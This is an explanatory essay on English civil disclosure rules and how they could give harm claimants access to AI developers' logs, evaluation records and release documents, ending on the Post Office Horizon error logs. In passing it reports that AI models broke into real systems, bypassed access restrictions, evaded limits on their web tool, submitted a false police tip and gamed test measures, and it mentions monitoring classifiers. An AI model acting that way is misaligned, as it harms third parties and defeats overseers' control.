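# English civil disclosure rules as a model for access to AI developers' logs and evaluation records in harm lawsuits

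## What disclosure is and which records AI developers hold

Disclosure is the process by which each party to a civil claim in England and Wales states which relevant documents exist and lets the other side see them, including documents that damage its own case. It matters most when one side holds nearly all the evidence, as the defendant usually does when someone claims that an AI system harmed them. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about a medicine and the user who follows it falls ill. The user may have screenshots, but the company that built the system has the other records: the exact version of the model that answered, the hidden instructions it was running under, the scores that safety filters gave each message, the tests that staff ran before release and the emails in which they argued about the results. Those records could prove the claim, or they could defeat it by showing, for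 instance, that the chatbot told the user four times to ring a doctor. The claimant starts without them and may have to justify a request for particular records before having seen any. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, traces this problem through earlier technology cases.

### From letter of claim to trial

An English claim normally begins with a letter of claim telling the defendant what went wrong and what loss followed. The defendant investigates and replies. If this doesn't resolve the dispute, the claimant issues a claim form at court and sets out the facts and legal grounds in particulars of claim, and the defendant responds with a defence. A judge then sets a timetable, often at a procedural hearing called a case management conference. Disclosure comes next, usually followed by witness statements and expert reports,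 and then the trial.

This is hard on claimants in technical cases, who have to allege what the developer did wrong before reading its files. Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which governs disclosure in most injury claims, allows a court to order disclosure before proceedings start. The applicant and respondent must both be likely parties to the eventual claim, the respondent must be someone who would later have to disclose the documents anyway, and early disclosure must be desirable to resolve the dispute fairly, avoid a claim or save costs. A court can also order disclosure from someone outside the case if the documents are likely to help the applicant's case or hurt another party's, and disclosure is necessary to resolve the claim fairly or save costs.

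Part 31 does not apply to small claims or to most cases in the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes. Those courts have used their own disclosure rules, Practice Direction 57AD (PD 57AD), since October 2022. Hogan Lovells' *Disclosure of documents in civil proceedings in England and Wales* (2025), a law firm's guide, treats Part 31 and PD 57AD as parallel regimes. Under Part 31, each party to a substantial claim must file a report at least 14 days before the first case management conference, describing what relevant documents may exist, where they are, how it stores the electronic ones and roughly what disclosure would cost. Claims that include personal injury are exempt unless the court orders otherwise. A person suing a developer over an injury would therefore have to ask for the early description of the developer's records that a business suing over lost profits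 could expect.

### What counts as a document, and what a party may withhold

Under Part 31, a document is "anything in which information of any description is recorded". The practice direction that supplements it extends this to databases, back-up systems, deleted files and metadata (information stored about a file, such as its date and author). Chat logs and spreadsheets of test scores plainly qualify.

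The duty to disclose covers only documents that a party controls or has controlled. Control means physical possession, a right to possession, or a right to inspect or take copies. A developer that keeps its logs on a cloud provider's servers still controls them if it has the right to retrieve them. Getting records is harder for a claimant who sues a shop or clinic whose chatbot runs on a developer's model. That business may hold the conversation logs but have no right to see the developer's tests. The claimant then needs a disclosure order against the developer as a non-party, or has to sue it as well.

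Disclosure and inspection are separate steps. A party discloses a document by stating that it exists or has existed, normally in a list, after a reasonable and proportionate search. The list must identify documents the party no longer has and explain what happened to them. If the party is a company, a named person must certify that it has met its disclosure duty. Inspection is the right to read the listed documents and obtain copies. A party may refuse inspection of a category of documents if it would be disproportionate, or of a document that the party has a right or duty to withhold. The other side can ask a judge to rule on the refusal.

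The most common such right is privilege, which covers confidential communications made for legal advice or mainly for litigation. *A basic guide to disclosure*, by the law firm Weightmans, explains that legal advice is protected so that clients can tell their solicitors everything without fear that an opponent will use it. An engineer's account of a failed safety test is probably privileged if it is written for the company's solicitors so that they can advise on the failure, but a message to a colleague about the test is not. Commercial secrecy gives no such right by itself, though a judge can restrict who sees a sensitive document. The recipient may use disclosed documents only for the claim in question until they come up at a public hearing, and the court can extend the restriction beyond that point.

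Discovery, the American counterpart of disclosure, also includes sworn questioning of witnesses before trial, which English procedure does not ordinarily allow. American parties get most documents by requesting them from each other. An English party giving standard disclosure, the usual form under Part 31, must search for documents that damage its own case and list them without being asked.

### The records and what each could prove

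Most injury claims are based on negligence. The claimant has to show what happened, what the developer knew or ought to have known, and what it could reasonably have done instead. Different records are relevant to each point.

Conversation logs are the best evidence of what happened. They can record the exact words, the time and the version of the model, and where the system works as an agent, browsing the web or running code by itself, they can also record each action it took. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The logs were detailed enough for its investigators to number every action in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours and read the reasoning the model had written before each one. The investigators were more cautious about motive. The company had first accepted the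 models' written statements that they were in a simulation, but later decided that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from them. Developers guard logs chiefly because they contain other people's private information. A claimant's own conversation raises little difficulty, but a request for other users' conversations, to show that the same thing had happened before, would include medical worries, confessions and family quarrels from people who have no part in the case.

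Many developers also run classifiers, automated filters that score messages or actions for signs of danger. A flag from a classifier can show that the company's systems detected a risk at a particular minute, and the record of what followed can show whether anyone acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment; when it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A developer with such a classifier would struggle to argue that nobody could have known about a flagged attempt. Most flags are much weaker evidence, and a flag alone does little to show that anyone knew anything. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, the first pass flagged 9.2 million, and closer review found the four incidents the company already knew of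 and no others as serious. Developers also have a security reason to keep classifier details secret, since anyone who learns what a classifier looks for can evade it.

Training documentation covers the data, methods and decisions that went into a model. It could show that a developer rewarded the behaviour that later caused the harm, or had a safer method available but did not use it. Companies regard this information as commercially sensitive, and lists of training data can also invite copyright claims. It is doubtful how much the documentation would prove about a single injury. After the break-ins, Anthropic reviewed its own training data to find out why one model had explained away the evidence that its targets were real. Even with complete access and its own researchers, it found no single root cause. It did find that adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced the fault, which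 could help a claimant argue that a remedy was feasible.

Evaluation records (the plans, results and discussion of tests) mainly help to show what a developer knew. Developers publish some of this material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports tests of prohibited uses, of computer use and of "reward hacking", where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The records behind such a summary include individual runs, discarded drafts and arguments over what a bad score meant. Gaps in testing are also relevant. Anthropic conceded that before the break-ins it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Outside testers create some of these records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of the model Claude Mythos 5, and in 9 of 43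 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Whether a developer controls an outside tester's files depends on its right to inspect or copy them. Developers have good reason to keep tests private, because a test loses its value once models can train on the answers, and detailed results may describe dangerous abilities. They also fear that frank internal criticism will read badly in court.

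Records of release decisions include the minutes, risk assessments and sign-offs behind a launch. They can be evidence of both knowledge and feasibility, since they can show which risks the decision-makers were told about, which safeguards they considered, and how much money or delay those safeguards would have involved. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities required them. A claimant would hope to find records showing that a developer chose to launch early despite similar doubts. Such records often mix business plans with legal advice, so a developer may have to separate the privileged passages from the rest.

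An incident report is an account written after something has gone wrong. If it predates the claimant's injury, it can show that the developer had warning. It may also come close to an admission that prevention was possible. Anthropic, for example, calculated that the filters it ships with one public model would have blocked all three break-ins it studied in depth. Developers may also revise their reports. In July 2026 Anthropic described the events as closer to operational failures, but in its September version it reported finding recklessness and biased reasoning in the models. A claimant would want both versions and the drafts in between, because Part 31 treats an altered or annotated copy as a separate document when the alteration matters to the case. Besides liability, developers worry about exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. They may also claim privilege, which for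 an accident report depends on the main purpose it was written for.

The last type of record is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They contain no readable account of events, but they can be used for experiments. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed what they could see and watched whether they behaved differently. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An expert could test in the same way whether a warning or a filter would have prevented an injury, but would have to repeat the test more than once because a model's answers vary from run to run. The weights are the most dangerous record to hand over, because anyone who copies them can run the model. An expert can do much of this work by querying the right version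 of the model on the developer's own machines, if the developer has kept that version.

### What a developer can reconstruct

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, gives some idea of how much a developer can recover when it looks. It sorts the conduct into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. An outside observer would probably not have noticed the last of these. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each government agency involved.

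In one case, police held a copy of a message written by an AI model but needed the developer's records to connect it with the model and its task. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was following an instruction to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police knew nothing of this until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam.

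A report of this kind still contains only what the company chose to publish. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts also found only three of the break-ins, missing a set of files that contained a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered that one only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched 481 million transcripts, and a claimant could cite that search against any developer who says that its records are too numerous to search. The developer could fairly answer that those transcripts came mostly from Anthropic's own tests and training, and that searching customers' private conversations is a different matter.

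### What may already be gone

None of this helps if the record no longer exists. Users' conversations are the most likely to be lost, because users can delete them and the companies then delete their own copies. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Record | Company | How long the company keeps it |
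|---|---|---|
| Chat that the user deletes | Anthropic, consumer accounts | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Chat that the user deletes | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days |
| Temporary chat that the user does not save | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Up to 30 days |
| Text of a chat flagged as breaking the usage policy | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for a flagged chat | Anthropic | Up to 7 years |
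| Chats that the user allows for training | Anthropic, consumer accounts | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Feedback and the data attached to it | Anthropic | 5 years |

Anthropic applies the same periods to flagged chats on its business products, with two years for the conversation and seven for the filter's score. An injured person in England ordinarily has three years to start a claim. Someone who sued in the third year might find that the company still had the score rating the exchange as dangerous but no longer had the conversation. Chats stored for training raise another problem, since a company that has removed the identifying details may be unable to find the claimant's chats.

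OpenAI makes an exception for deleted chats that security or legal obligations require it to keep longer, and Anthropic may keep chats as the law requires or to resolve disputes. A claimant who writes promptly, identifies the account and asks the company to preserve its records has reason to expect those exceptions to apply. A claimant who waits until two months after the user or a grieving relative has cleared the chat history may be too late.

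English judges have dealt with disputes over decisive records hidden inside a Post Office accounting system, diesel engines, a search engine and an image generator, and American judges are now dealing with disputes over OpenAI's chat logs. Each of these disputes raises the same questions as any claim against an AI developer: what records the party asked for, who held them, how the court limited the search, who could see the results, and what happened if the holder's disclosure was inadequate.

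## The English search duty and its proportionality limits

How hard a developer must look for its own records depends on which English court hears the claim. Part 31 normally governs disclosure when a person injured by an AI system sues, while a business's claim for financial loss may be heard in the Business and Property Courts under PD 57AD. Both regimes require only a reasonable and proportionate search, and they differ mainly in who has to justify it. In an injury claim, a judge will usually order a search as a matter of routine, and the developer then decides how far to take it. A party in the Business and Property Courts is entitled to a search only if a judge agrees that it is worth the cost.

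### From a train of inquiry to a reasonable search

For over a century the duty was much wider. In an 1882 case involving the Peruvian Guano Company, Lord Justice Brett held that a party must produce any document that might fairly lead its opponent to "a train of inquiry" that could help the opponent's case or damage the party's own. The ALRC, Australia's law reform commission, quotes the passage in full. A party had to produce even a document that proved nothing itself if it might lead to one that did. Under that test, someone suing an AI developer could ask for staff lists and meeting calendars on the chance that they led to a warning email.

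According to the Law Society Gazette, by the 1990s litigants routinely wasted hours and thousands of pounds on large numbers of documents that hardly anyone used at trial. The Civil Procedure Rules, in force from 26 April 1999, replaced the old test with standard disclosure and a duty to make a reasonable search.

Judges could still order a train-of-inquiry search in an unusual case. Boris Berezovsky asked for one in 2010, while suing his fellow businessman Roman Abramovich for more than $3.5 billion. Gloster (2010), in *Berezovsky v Abramovich*, accepted that a case that large and serious might eventually justify the search, but refused the request as premature. Berezovsky wanted the wider search on practically every issue, before either side had given standard disclosure, and had no evidence of what material the parties would have to look through. The judge wanted an identifiable class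 of documents, a link to a specific issue and some explanation of what inquiry the documents might lead to. A claimant who asked an AI developer for everything its safety team had ever written would fail for the same reasons.

From April 2013 judges could choose from a menu of orders instead of ordering standard disclosure every time. A working group that the same judge, by then Lady Justice Gloster, chaired from 2016 found that lawyers and judges made little use of the menu. It also found that the data open to disclosure had grown "often to unmanageable proportions" (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2017). *Proposed Disclosure Pilot* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2017) records that much of the pressure for change came from the GC100, which represents senior lawyers at Britain's largest listed companies. The working group proposed a graded set of orders, which the Business and Property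 Courts tried out from January 2019 and later adopted permanently as PD 57AD. It was trying to fix commercial cases in which both sides hold a great many documents, which is a different problem from that of an individual with a few screenshots suing a company that holds everything else.

### Part 31: a search that the developer designs

A party giving standard disclosure must list the documents it relies on, those that damage its own case, and those that damage or support another party's case. A few practice directions also require particular documents. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a medicine, the developer would have to list the test results it planned to use in its defence and any showing that the chatbot had got similar questions wrong. It would not have to list a document merely because it might lead to other useful evidence. Exton explains in *Case management is key to the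 appropriate level of disclosure* that the duty begins only when a court orders disclosure.

Rule 31.7 lists four factors for deciding whether a search is reasonable:

- the number of documents involved
- the nature and complexity of the proceedings
- how easy and how expensive it is to retrieve any particular document
- the significance of any document that the search is likely to find

These factors justify a search for some AI records more easily than for others. The claimant's own conversation sits in one account, costs little to retrieve and is central to the claim, so a developer could hardly justify leaving it out. The minutes of a release decision are few and important. Searching every user's conversations for similar incidents is much harder to justify, because there may be hundreds of millions of conversations and nearly all will be irrelevant. Evaluation records fall in between.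 A developer that files its results by model version can find them quickly, but the staff messages discussing them may be scattered across several systems.

The developer makes these judgements itself, before the claimant knows what exists. It must then explain them in its disclosure statement, the signed declaration that accompanies the list of documents. The Ministry of Justice publishes a template with blanks for the dates, places, categories and types of device that the party did not search, and for the keywords it used. If the party narrowed the search to save money, it must give its reasons, such as the expense of going further or the marginal relevance of what it left out. A person who signs a false statement without an honest belief in its truth risks contempt of court proceedings.

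A good disclosure statement shows the limits of the search clearly enough for the claimant to challenge them. If a developer states that it searched its email but not its internal messaging service, the claimant can apply for specific disclosure under rule 31.12, arguing that engineers discuss failed tests on that service. The judge can order the developer to disclose particular documents, or to carry out a defined search and disclose the results. The claimant must support the application with evidence, but if the judge finds that the original search was inadequate, the court will usually order whatever is needed to correct this. An order for specific disclosure can extend to documents that might start a train of inquiry, so the 1882 test survives as an exception.

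The search duty's weak point is that claimants don't know the developer's systems. A hospital patient's solicitor knows that clinical notes exist and roughly what they contain, and the Ministry of Justice publishes a standard direction requiring the hospital to keep the originals and let the patient's experts inspect them. Nobody has written an equivalent direction for model evaluations. The developer is supposed to identify any category of documents it didn't search because searching would be unreasonable, but a claimant who has never heard of its test database may not notice that the database is missing from a list of places searched.

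A claimant can get particular records in two other ways. First, a party may inspect any document that its opponent mentions in a statement of case or witness statement. A developer that pleads that its model "passed all pre-release safety tests" might therefore avoid mentioning the test report itself, so that the claimant does not gain a right to read it. Second, since 6 April 2026, rule 31.12A has allowed a court to order a party to ask anyone else for documents that may support or harm any party's case. Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2026), a barristers' newsletter, points out that the recipient does not have to comply, but that the applicant avoids the strict test of necessity for an order against a non-party. A court could therefore order a clinic whose chatbot runs on somebody else's model to ask the developer for the test results. The developer might comply to keep the clinic's business,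 but if it refused, the claimant would still need a compulsory order. The Ministry of Justice's *193rd Update* added the same power to PD 57AD on the same day.

### Injury claims and the menu of orders

Rule 31.5 lists the disclosure options introduced in 2013. At the first case management conference, the judge can dispense with disclosure, order each party to produce the documents it relies on and request specific others, or order disclosure issue by issue, a train-of-inquiry search, standard disclosure or anything else that seems appropriate. The judge can also direct who searches, where, for what and over which dates. Morrey-Jones and Murphy, an e-disclosure consultant and a barrister, describe another option, known as "keys to the warehouse", in which a party gives its opponent controlled access to its documents and lets the opponent search them. They expected such orders to be rare,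 because the party opening its files cannot be sure that the other side will take only what is relevant. An AI developer with other people's conversations on its servers would have an even stronger objection.

The procedures in rule 31.5 do not apply to a claim that includes personal injury unless the court orders otherwise. The Civil Procedure Rules define personal injury broadly enough to cover death and damage to someone's mental condition, so most suits over harm from a chatbot would count as personal injury claims. The exclusion also covers mixed claims. If a man follows a chatbot's investment advice, loses his savings and sues for both the money and the depression that followed, the whole claim falls outside rule 31.5 because it includes the depression.

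Until 2024 the rule also provided that, in these claims, an order to give disclosure meant standard disclosure unless the judge said otherwise. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2024* deleted that paragraph, so the starting point for an injury claim is now in the rules on case management, not in Part 31. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 29*, which covers larger and more complex claims, a court giving directions without a hearing will generally order standard disclosure. Parties and judges drafting directions must also start from the published standard directions, which provide for standard disclosure by list. The parties can agree on less, and a judge holding a case management conference can ask what disclosure, if any, is necessary.

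Someone suing an AI developer can therefore expect an order for a search that covers documents harmful to the developer's case, without first having to prove that the search is worth making. But the developer is exempt from the early report and does not have to discuss a search plan with the claimant a week before the conference. The claimant may get no real description of the developer's records until the disclosure statement, which arrives after the search is over.

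The claimant's best answer is to ask the judge to "otherwise order" and apply the menu. Rule 31.5 gives no test for when a judge should agree, but the argument is sensible because the exemption suits accident claims with familiar records, unlike those in an AI claim. The developer might not object, because the menu also allows a judge to confine the search to named systems and dates at the outset. This is safer for the developer than choosing its own limits and having to defend them a year later.

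### PD 57AD: duties that apply before any order

The duties in the Business and Property Courts start earlier. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, a person or company that knows it may become a party to a claim must take reasonable steps to preserve documents that may be relevant. It must suspend their routine deletion and write to any current or former employees who may hold the only copies. It must also take reasonable steps to stop agents and outside suppliers, which for an AI developer could include a cloud provider or a contractor that runs its tests, from deleting documents they hold for it. Its lawyers must obtain written confirmation that it has taken these steps, and each party must confirm them again when it serves its particulars of claim or defence.

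For chat logs, timing is the most important item in this list. A developer that deletes chats after 30 days must make an exception as soon as it knows that a claim may follow, and cannot wait for a court order. The duty covers only documents that may be relevant, so one customer's complaint does not oblige the developer to keep every user's conversations. Injury claimants have somewhat less protection. Practice Direction 31B, which supplements Part 31, requires lawyers to warn their clients to keep electronic documents once litigation is in prospect, and the standard directions can include an order to retain them, but neither is as detailed about former staff and outside suppliers.

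The second early duty is to disclose known adverse documents, whether or not the court orders any other disclosure. A document is adverse if it contradicts or materially damages the party's version of events on a disputed issue, or supports an opponent's version. It is "known" if the party is aware of it without searching further. A company is taken to know whatever is known by anyone in it who is responsible for the events in dispute or for running the case. It must also take reasonable steps to check with people who once had that responsibility but have left, which is useful in the AI industry, where safety researchers often change employers. If the company knows that an adverse document exists but cannot find it, it must disclose that fact.

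At an AI developer, what the head of the testing team and the executive who approved a release know would almost certainly count as the developer's knowledge. If either remembers a report showing that the model gave dangerous answers, the developer has to disclose it unless it is privileged. The knowledge of a junior tester who saw the report but had no responsibility for the outcome might not count. Logs that nobody has read fall outside the duty, however damaging they are. On the wording of the rule, so does a conversation that an automated filter flagged but no responsible employee opened. The duty therefore covers damaging records that a developer found when investigating an incident, but only an order to search can reach those it never looked for.

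Initial Disclosure is narrower. Each party supplies, with its statement of case, the key documents it relied on and any others its opponents need to understand the case they have to meet. It does not have to search for anything new or include adverse documents. The parties can agree to dispense with Initial Disclosure, and it is not required if it would involve more than about 1,000 pages or 200 documents, whichever is larger. A defendant abroad need not give it until it has acknowledged the claim without contesting the English court's jurisdiction. A claimant should therefore expect to receive the developer's published test summaries but not records of the discussions behind them.

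### Who has to justify a search

Anything more is called Extended Disclosure, and a party has to ask for it. Within 42 days of the final statement of case, the claimant drafts a short list of Issues for Disclosure. These are the key disputed questions that a judge will need documents from the time of the events to decide. For each issue, the claimant proposes one of five Disclosure Models, labelled A to E. The defendant has 21 days to respond. The two sides then fill in a joint questionnaire about their data, and the judge settles any remaining disagreements, usually at the first case management conference.

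No one has a presumptive right to Models C, D or E, which involve searching. The party asking has to show that its request is appropriate, reasonable and proportionate, and the judge considers seven factors in paragraph 6.4:

1. the nature and complexity of the issues
2. the importance of the case, including any remedy other than money
3. the likelihood that documents exist which would help to prove or disprove a claim or defence
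4. the number of documents
5. the ease and expense of searching for and retrieving any particular document
6. each party's financial position
7. the need to deal with the case quickly, fairly and at proportionate cost

American federal courts weigh similar considerations in discovery. The third factor is awkward for a claimant suing an AI developer, who needs some reason to believe that useful records exist before seeing any. Published material can supply that reason. For example, if a developer's system card reports that it tested a model for reward hacking, the claimant can point out that the summary must have been based on results. This is harder to do when a developer publishes little, so the factor unfortunately favours secretive developers.

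The sixth factor favours small developers over large ones. A company worth hundreds of billions of pounds will struggle to argue that it cannot afford to search one team's files. A start-up with 12 employees that adapted someone else's model may have a very good argument against searching, particularly if the search would occupy its only two engineers for a month.

### One request under five Models

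A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the choice of Disclosure Model. A wholesaler licenses an AI purchasing agent that runs on version 3.2 of a developer's model. The agent exceeds its spending limit and orders £2 million of unwanted stock. The wholesaler sues in the Business and Property Courts and asks for the evaluation records of version 3.2. The Issue for Disclosure is whether the developer knew before release that this version could exceed a spending limit.

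| Model | What the developer must do | What the wholesaler might see |
|---|---|---|
| A | Disclose known adverse documents, with no new search | A report that the head of testing remembers, showing that version 3.2 broke its limits |
| B | Do the same, and add the key documents behind its defence and any needed to understand it | Also the test summary on which the defence relies |
| C | Search for particular documents or a narrow class approved by the judge | The plan, scored results and sign-off for the spending-limit tests |
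| D | Make a reasonable search for documents likely to support or harm either side's case on the issue | Also individual test runs, draft reports and staff messages about poor results |
| E | Search more widely, including for documents that may lead to others | Also records of earlier versions and of who attended the test meetings |

The duty to disclose known adverse documents continues under every Model. Models A and B would be enough if someone with responsibility remembered the relevant report, but they would miss a damaging result in a spreadsheet that no such person had ever read.

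Model C looks like the natural fit for a named model version, and a developer would probably favour it because the cost is predictable. But the wholesaler has to be precise. The Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Review Document*, the joint questionnaire, rules out requests for "any or all documents relating to" a subject and discourages long lists of requests. A good request might name the test plan, the scored results and the release sign-off for spending-limit tests run on version 3.2 in the three months before launch. The wholesaler could still miss the relevant records if the developer called those tests something else. It also has to propose its Model C requests before it receives the part of the questionnaire where the developer describes its data sources, its search methods and the employees whose files it would search. The judge can approve, refuse or narrow a request.

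Model D is the better choice for proving what the developer knew. A results table might show that the agent exceeded its limit in, say, 6 runs out of 200, but a message in which the release manager asks whether anyone will notice is much stronger evidence of knowledge. HSF Kramer's *Working group proposes pilot of new rules for disclosure* (2017), a law firm's account of the original scheme, describes Model D as broadly equivalent to standard disclosure. In practice, though, the wholesaler must argue successfully for roughly the same disclosure that an injury claimant can normally expect. The parties are also encouraged to leave out "narrative documents", which provide only background.

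Model E revives the Peruvian Guano test, and a judge may order it only in an exceptional case. Evidence that the developer had been hiding test results might justify the order, but a mere suspicion that more material must exist would not.

The judge can also order a different Model for each side, which suits a dispute where one party holds most of the evidence. The developer might give Model D disclosure on what it knew, while the wholesaler gives Model B. If the claim were worth less than £1 million, a simplified procedure would normally apply, offering only Models A, B and D. A small business could not then make a Model C request, and would have to persuade the judge to order Model D or go without a search.

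### Sampling, stages and software

The choice of Model leaves open how the developer should search. The judge can limit the search to certain dates, people, databases or keywords, and can order disclosure in stages. In the wholesaler's case, the first stage might be the summary results for version 3.2. If those showed no failures, disclosing the individual runs might not be worth the money. If they showed several, the wholesaler would have a much stronger case for disclosure of the runs and the messages about them.

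The judge can also order sampling, which means checking a representative selection of documents instead of all of them. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often something happens. If 3,000 randomly chosen test runs contain no breach of a spending limit, the court can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a sample is likely to miss very rare events. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents. If each had been in a single transcript, a random 1% sample, nearly five million transcripts, would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. A developer offering a sample should therefore have to explain what it is meant to establish.

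Evaluation results may be hard to read outside the system that produced them. The questionnaire asks each party to identify any specialist or proprietary software its opponent would need to review the data. Parties should generally supply electronic documents in a form that the recipient can search and display as well as the sender can. A developer that keeps results on an internal dashboard probably could not meet this standard by sending screenshots. The judge can also order the use of particular software. A party can black out material that is both confidential and irrelevant, such as another customer's name in a test log.

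When there are more than about 50,000 documents to review, parties that do not plan to use software to help sort them are expected to explain why. Some judges now go further. In *Henshaw J Talk to Leeds Business & Property Courts Forum*, Henshaw (2026) described a recent hearing at which he advised the parties to use AI rather than word searches for certain important categories of document. This weakens an AI developer's argument that its logs are too large to search, especially if the developer sells software that can read text. Searching the logs would still involve the cost of checking the software's output and raise privacy concerns for the people whose conversations it read.

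### What practitioners think of the newer rules

Many of the lawyers who use PD 57AD dislike it. The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026), published in July, summarises a survey that ran from 17 November 2025 to 4 February 2026 and drew 215 responses. Only 19% of respondents agreed that the reforms had been a success, while 64% disagreed, including 77% of barristers. Most respondents (67%) thought disclosure now accounts for a larger share of total case costs, 7% thought the share was about the same, and hardly anyone thought it had fallen. Of those who reported a rise, half put it at between 10% and 25%, and another 36% put it higher. Nearly half (47%) thought there were more contested disclosure applications than under Part 31, and 9% thought there were fewer.

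Respondents complained most often about the work required before anyone reads a document. They told Henshaw and his colleagues that drafting the list of issues alone could take a senior solicitor 25 to 40 hours. Several now sometimes advise clients not to sue because the early stages cost too much. This is a concern for using PD 57AD as a model for AI claims, where the claimant is often the poorer party and has to do much of the drafting.

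Respondents also supplied figures from recent cases. In 20 examples, the cost per document disclosed ranged from £4 to £333. At those rates, disclosing 5,000 documents would cost between £20,000 and about £1.7 million. Cost per document is a poor measure of efficiency, because it depends on how many relevant documents a search finds as well as on what the search costs. A developer that spent £33,300 searching a huge set of logs and found 100 relevant ones would have paid £333 for each, but those 100 might decide the case.

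The survey is better evidence of practitioners' frustrations than of the rules' effects. The respondents were solicitors and their firms, barristers, judges and companies that sell disclosure services, and most worked on London litigation. The published summary mentions no group of claimants or defendants among them. A few respondents answered more than once or could not be identified. Participation was voluntary, and Henshaw warned that such surveys tend to attract people with strong and often negative views. Data volumes have also grown since the reforms began, so costs might well have risen under the old rules too.

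Of the lawyers asked about their own recent cases, 54% thought the same exercise would have cost less under Part 31, and 7% thought it would have cost more. When asked how many documents Part 31 would have produced, 44% could not say, 27% thought the same number, 19% fewer and 11% more. Lawyers are fairly sure that the newer system is expensive, but they do not know whether it is better at finding evidence, which is what a person harmed by an AI system would most want to know.

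### What may change

Only 13% of respondents would keep PD 57AD essentially as it is, but 51% would keep it with changes, and more opposed a return to Part 31 (48%) than supported one (40%). Respondents generally supported the duty to disclose known adverse documents, the preservation duties, and the court's powers to order further disclosure after an inadequate search or to vary an earlier order. Many also saw value in Initial Disclosure in suitable cases. Henshaw had reported more hostility in an unofficial account in March, prepared with the help of AI. According to that account, many respondents found the preservation duties too onerous, especially the need to notify large numbers of employees, and some wanted to abolish Initial Disclosure. The July account is the safer guide to overall opinion, although the complaint about notifying employees would matter to any large developer.

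The Models fared worse, with most cases using Model D, hardly any using A or E, and 55% of respondents wanting fewer Models. Henshaw heard that Model C searches often expand until they look like Model D, and that reviewers mark documents relevant or irrelevant regardless of the Model. But some specialists praised the part of the questionnaire that deals with data sources, date ranges and the people who hold documents. Many respondents wanted that information to come before any argument about issues or Models.

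Requiring each side to describe its data at the start would help with AI claims more than any other proposal in the survey. A claimant who knew that a developer kept its test results in one database, its release approvals in another and its staff discussions on a messaging service could make a short, accurate request, and the developer would face fewer speculative demands. Henshaw outlined three packages that respondents had put forward. The first would abolish Issues for Disclosure and make Model D the default. The second would begin every case with a compulsory description of each side's data, followed by search terms and software settings only where needed. The third would return to Part 31 but add the duty to disclose known adverse documents, guidance on AI and an obligation to be open about data sources.

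The working group has ruled out a simple return to Part 31. An expanded group chaired by Mr Justice Butcher is preparing proposals to make PD 57AD simpler and cheaper, with less of the expense at the start. Any changes would go to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Disclosure Review Working Group considering simplification of Practice Direction 57AD* (2026), the group will consult before settling its recommendations. In July, the Judiciary's *Disclosure Review Working Group survey of legal sector stakeholders* (2026) gave the hoped-for date as later in 2026 or early 2027, but there was no sign of the consultation by early December.

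The group's remit is the Business and Property Courts, so its proposals will not help people injured by AI systems unless someone also amends Part 31.

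## The Post Office Horizon case and its error logs

The decisive records in Bates v Post Office were engineers' fault reports that another company kept, and the Post Office's solicitors at first questioned whether they existed. Someone who sues a business over a chatbot that another company built could face the same difficulties. Between 2017 and 2019, 555 current and former subpostmasters, who run branch post offices under contract, fought the Post Office in the High Court over its accounting system, Horizon. The Post Office had introduced Horizon in 2000, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed it should, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. The claimants said that faults in Horizon had created these shortfalls, which totalled about £18.7 million. The Post Office blamed carelessness or crime, and its counterclaims included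 fraud.

The subpostmasters had little evidence of their own. They could print a branch's transaction log, but only for the previous 42 days, later extended to 60. A Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to illustrate the length of one busy day's printout. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the trial judge, Fraser (2019), found that the subpostmasters could not trace the cause of a shortfall by themselves.

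### The Known Error Log and the PEAKs

Fujitsu's support engineers kept two linked sets of records. A PEAK recorded what a branch had reported in a single incident, what the engineers did about it and how they closed it. The Known Error Log contained an entry, called a KEL, for each problem the engineers had recognised, and later PEAKs about the same problem referred to that entry. Someone who read only the KEL could conclude that a fault had happened once, when dozens of PEAKs showed it recurring. An AI developer's nearest equivalents would be a list of known model failures and the incident tickets, test runs and flagged conversations on which the list was based.

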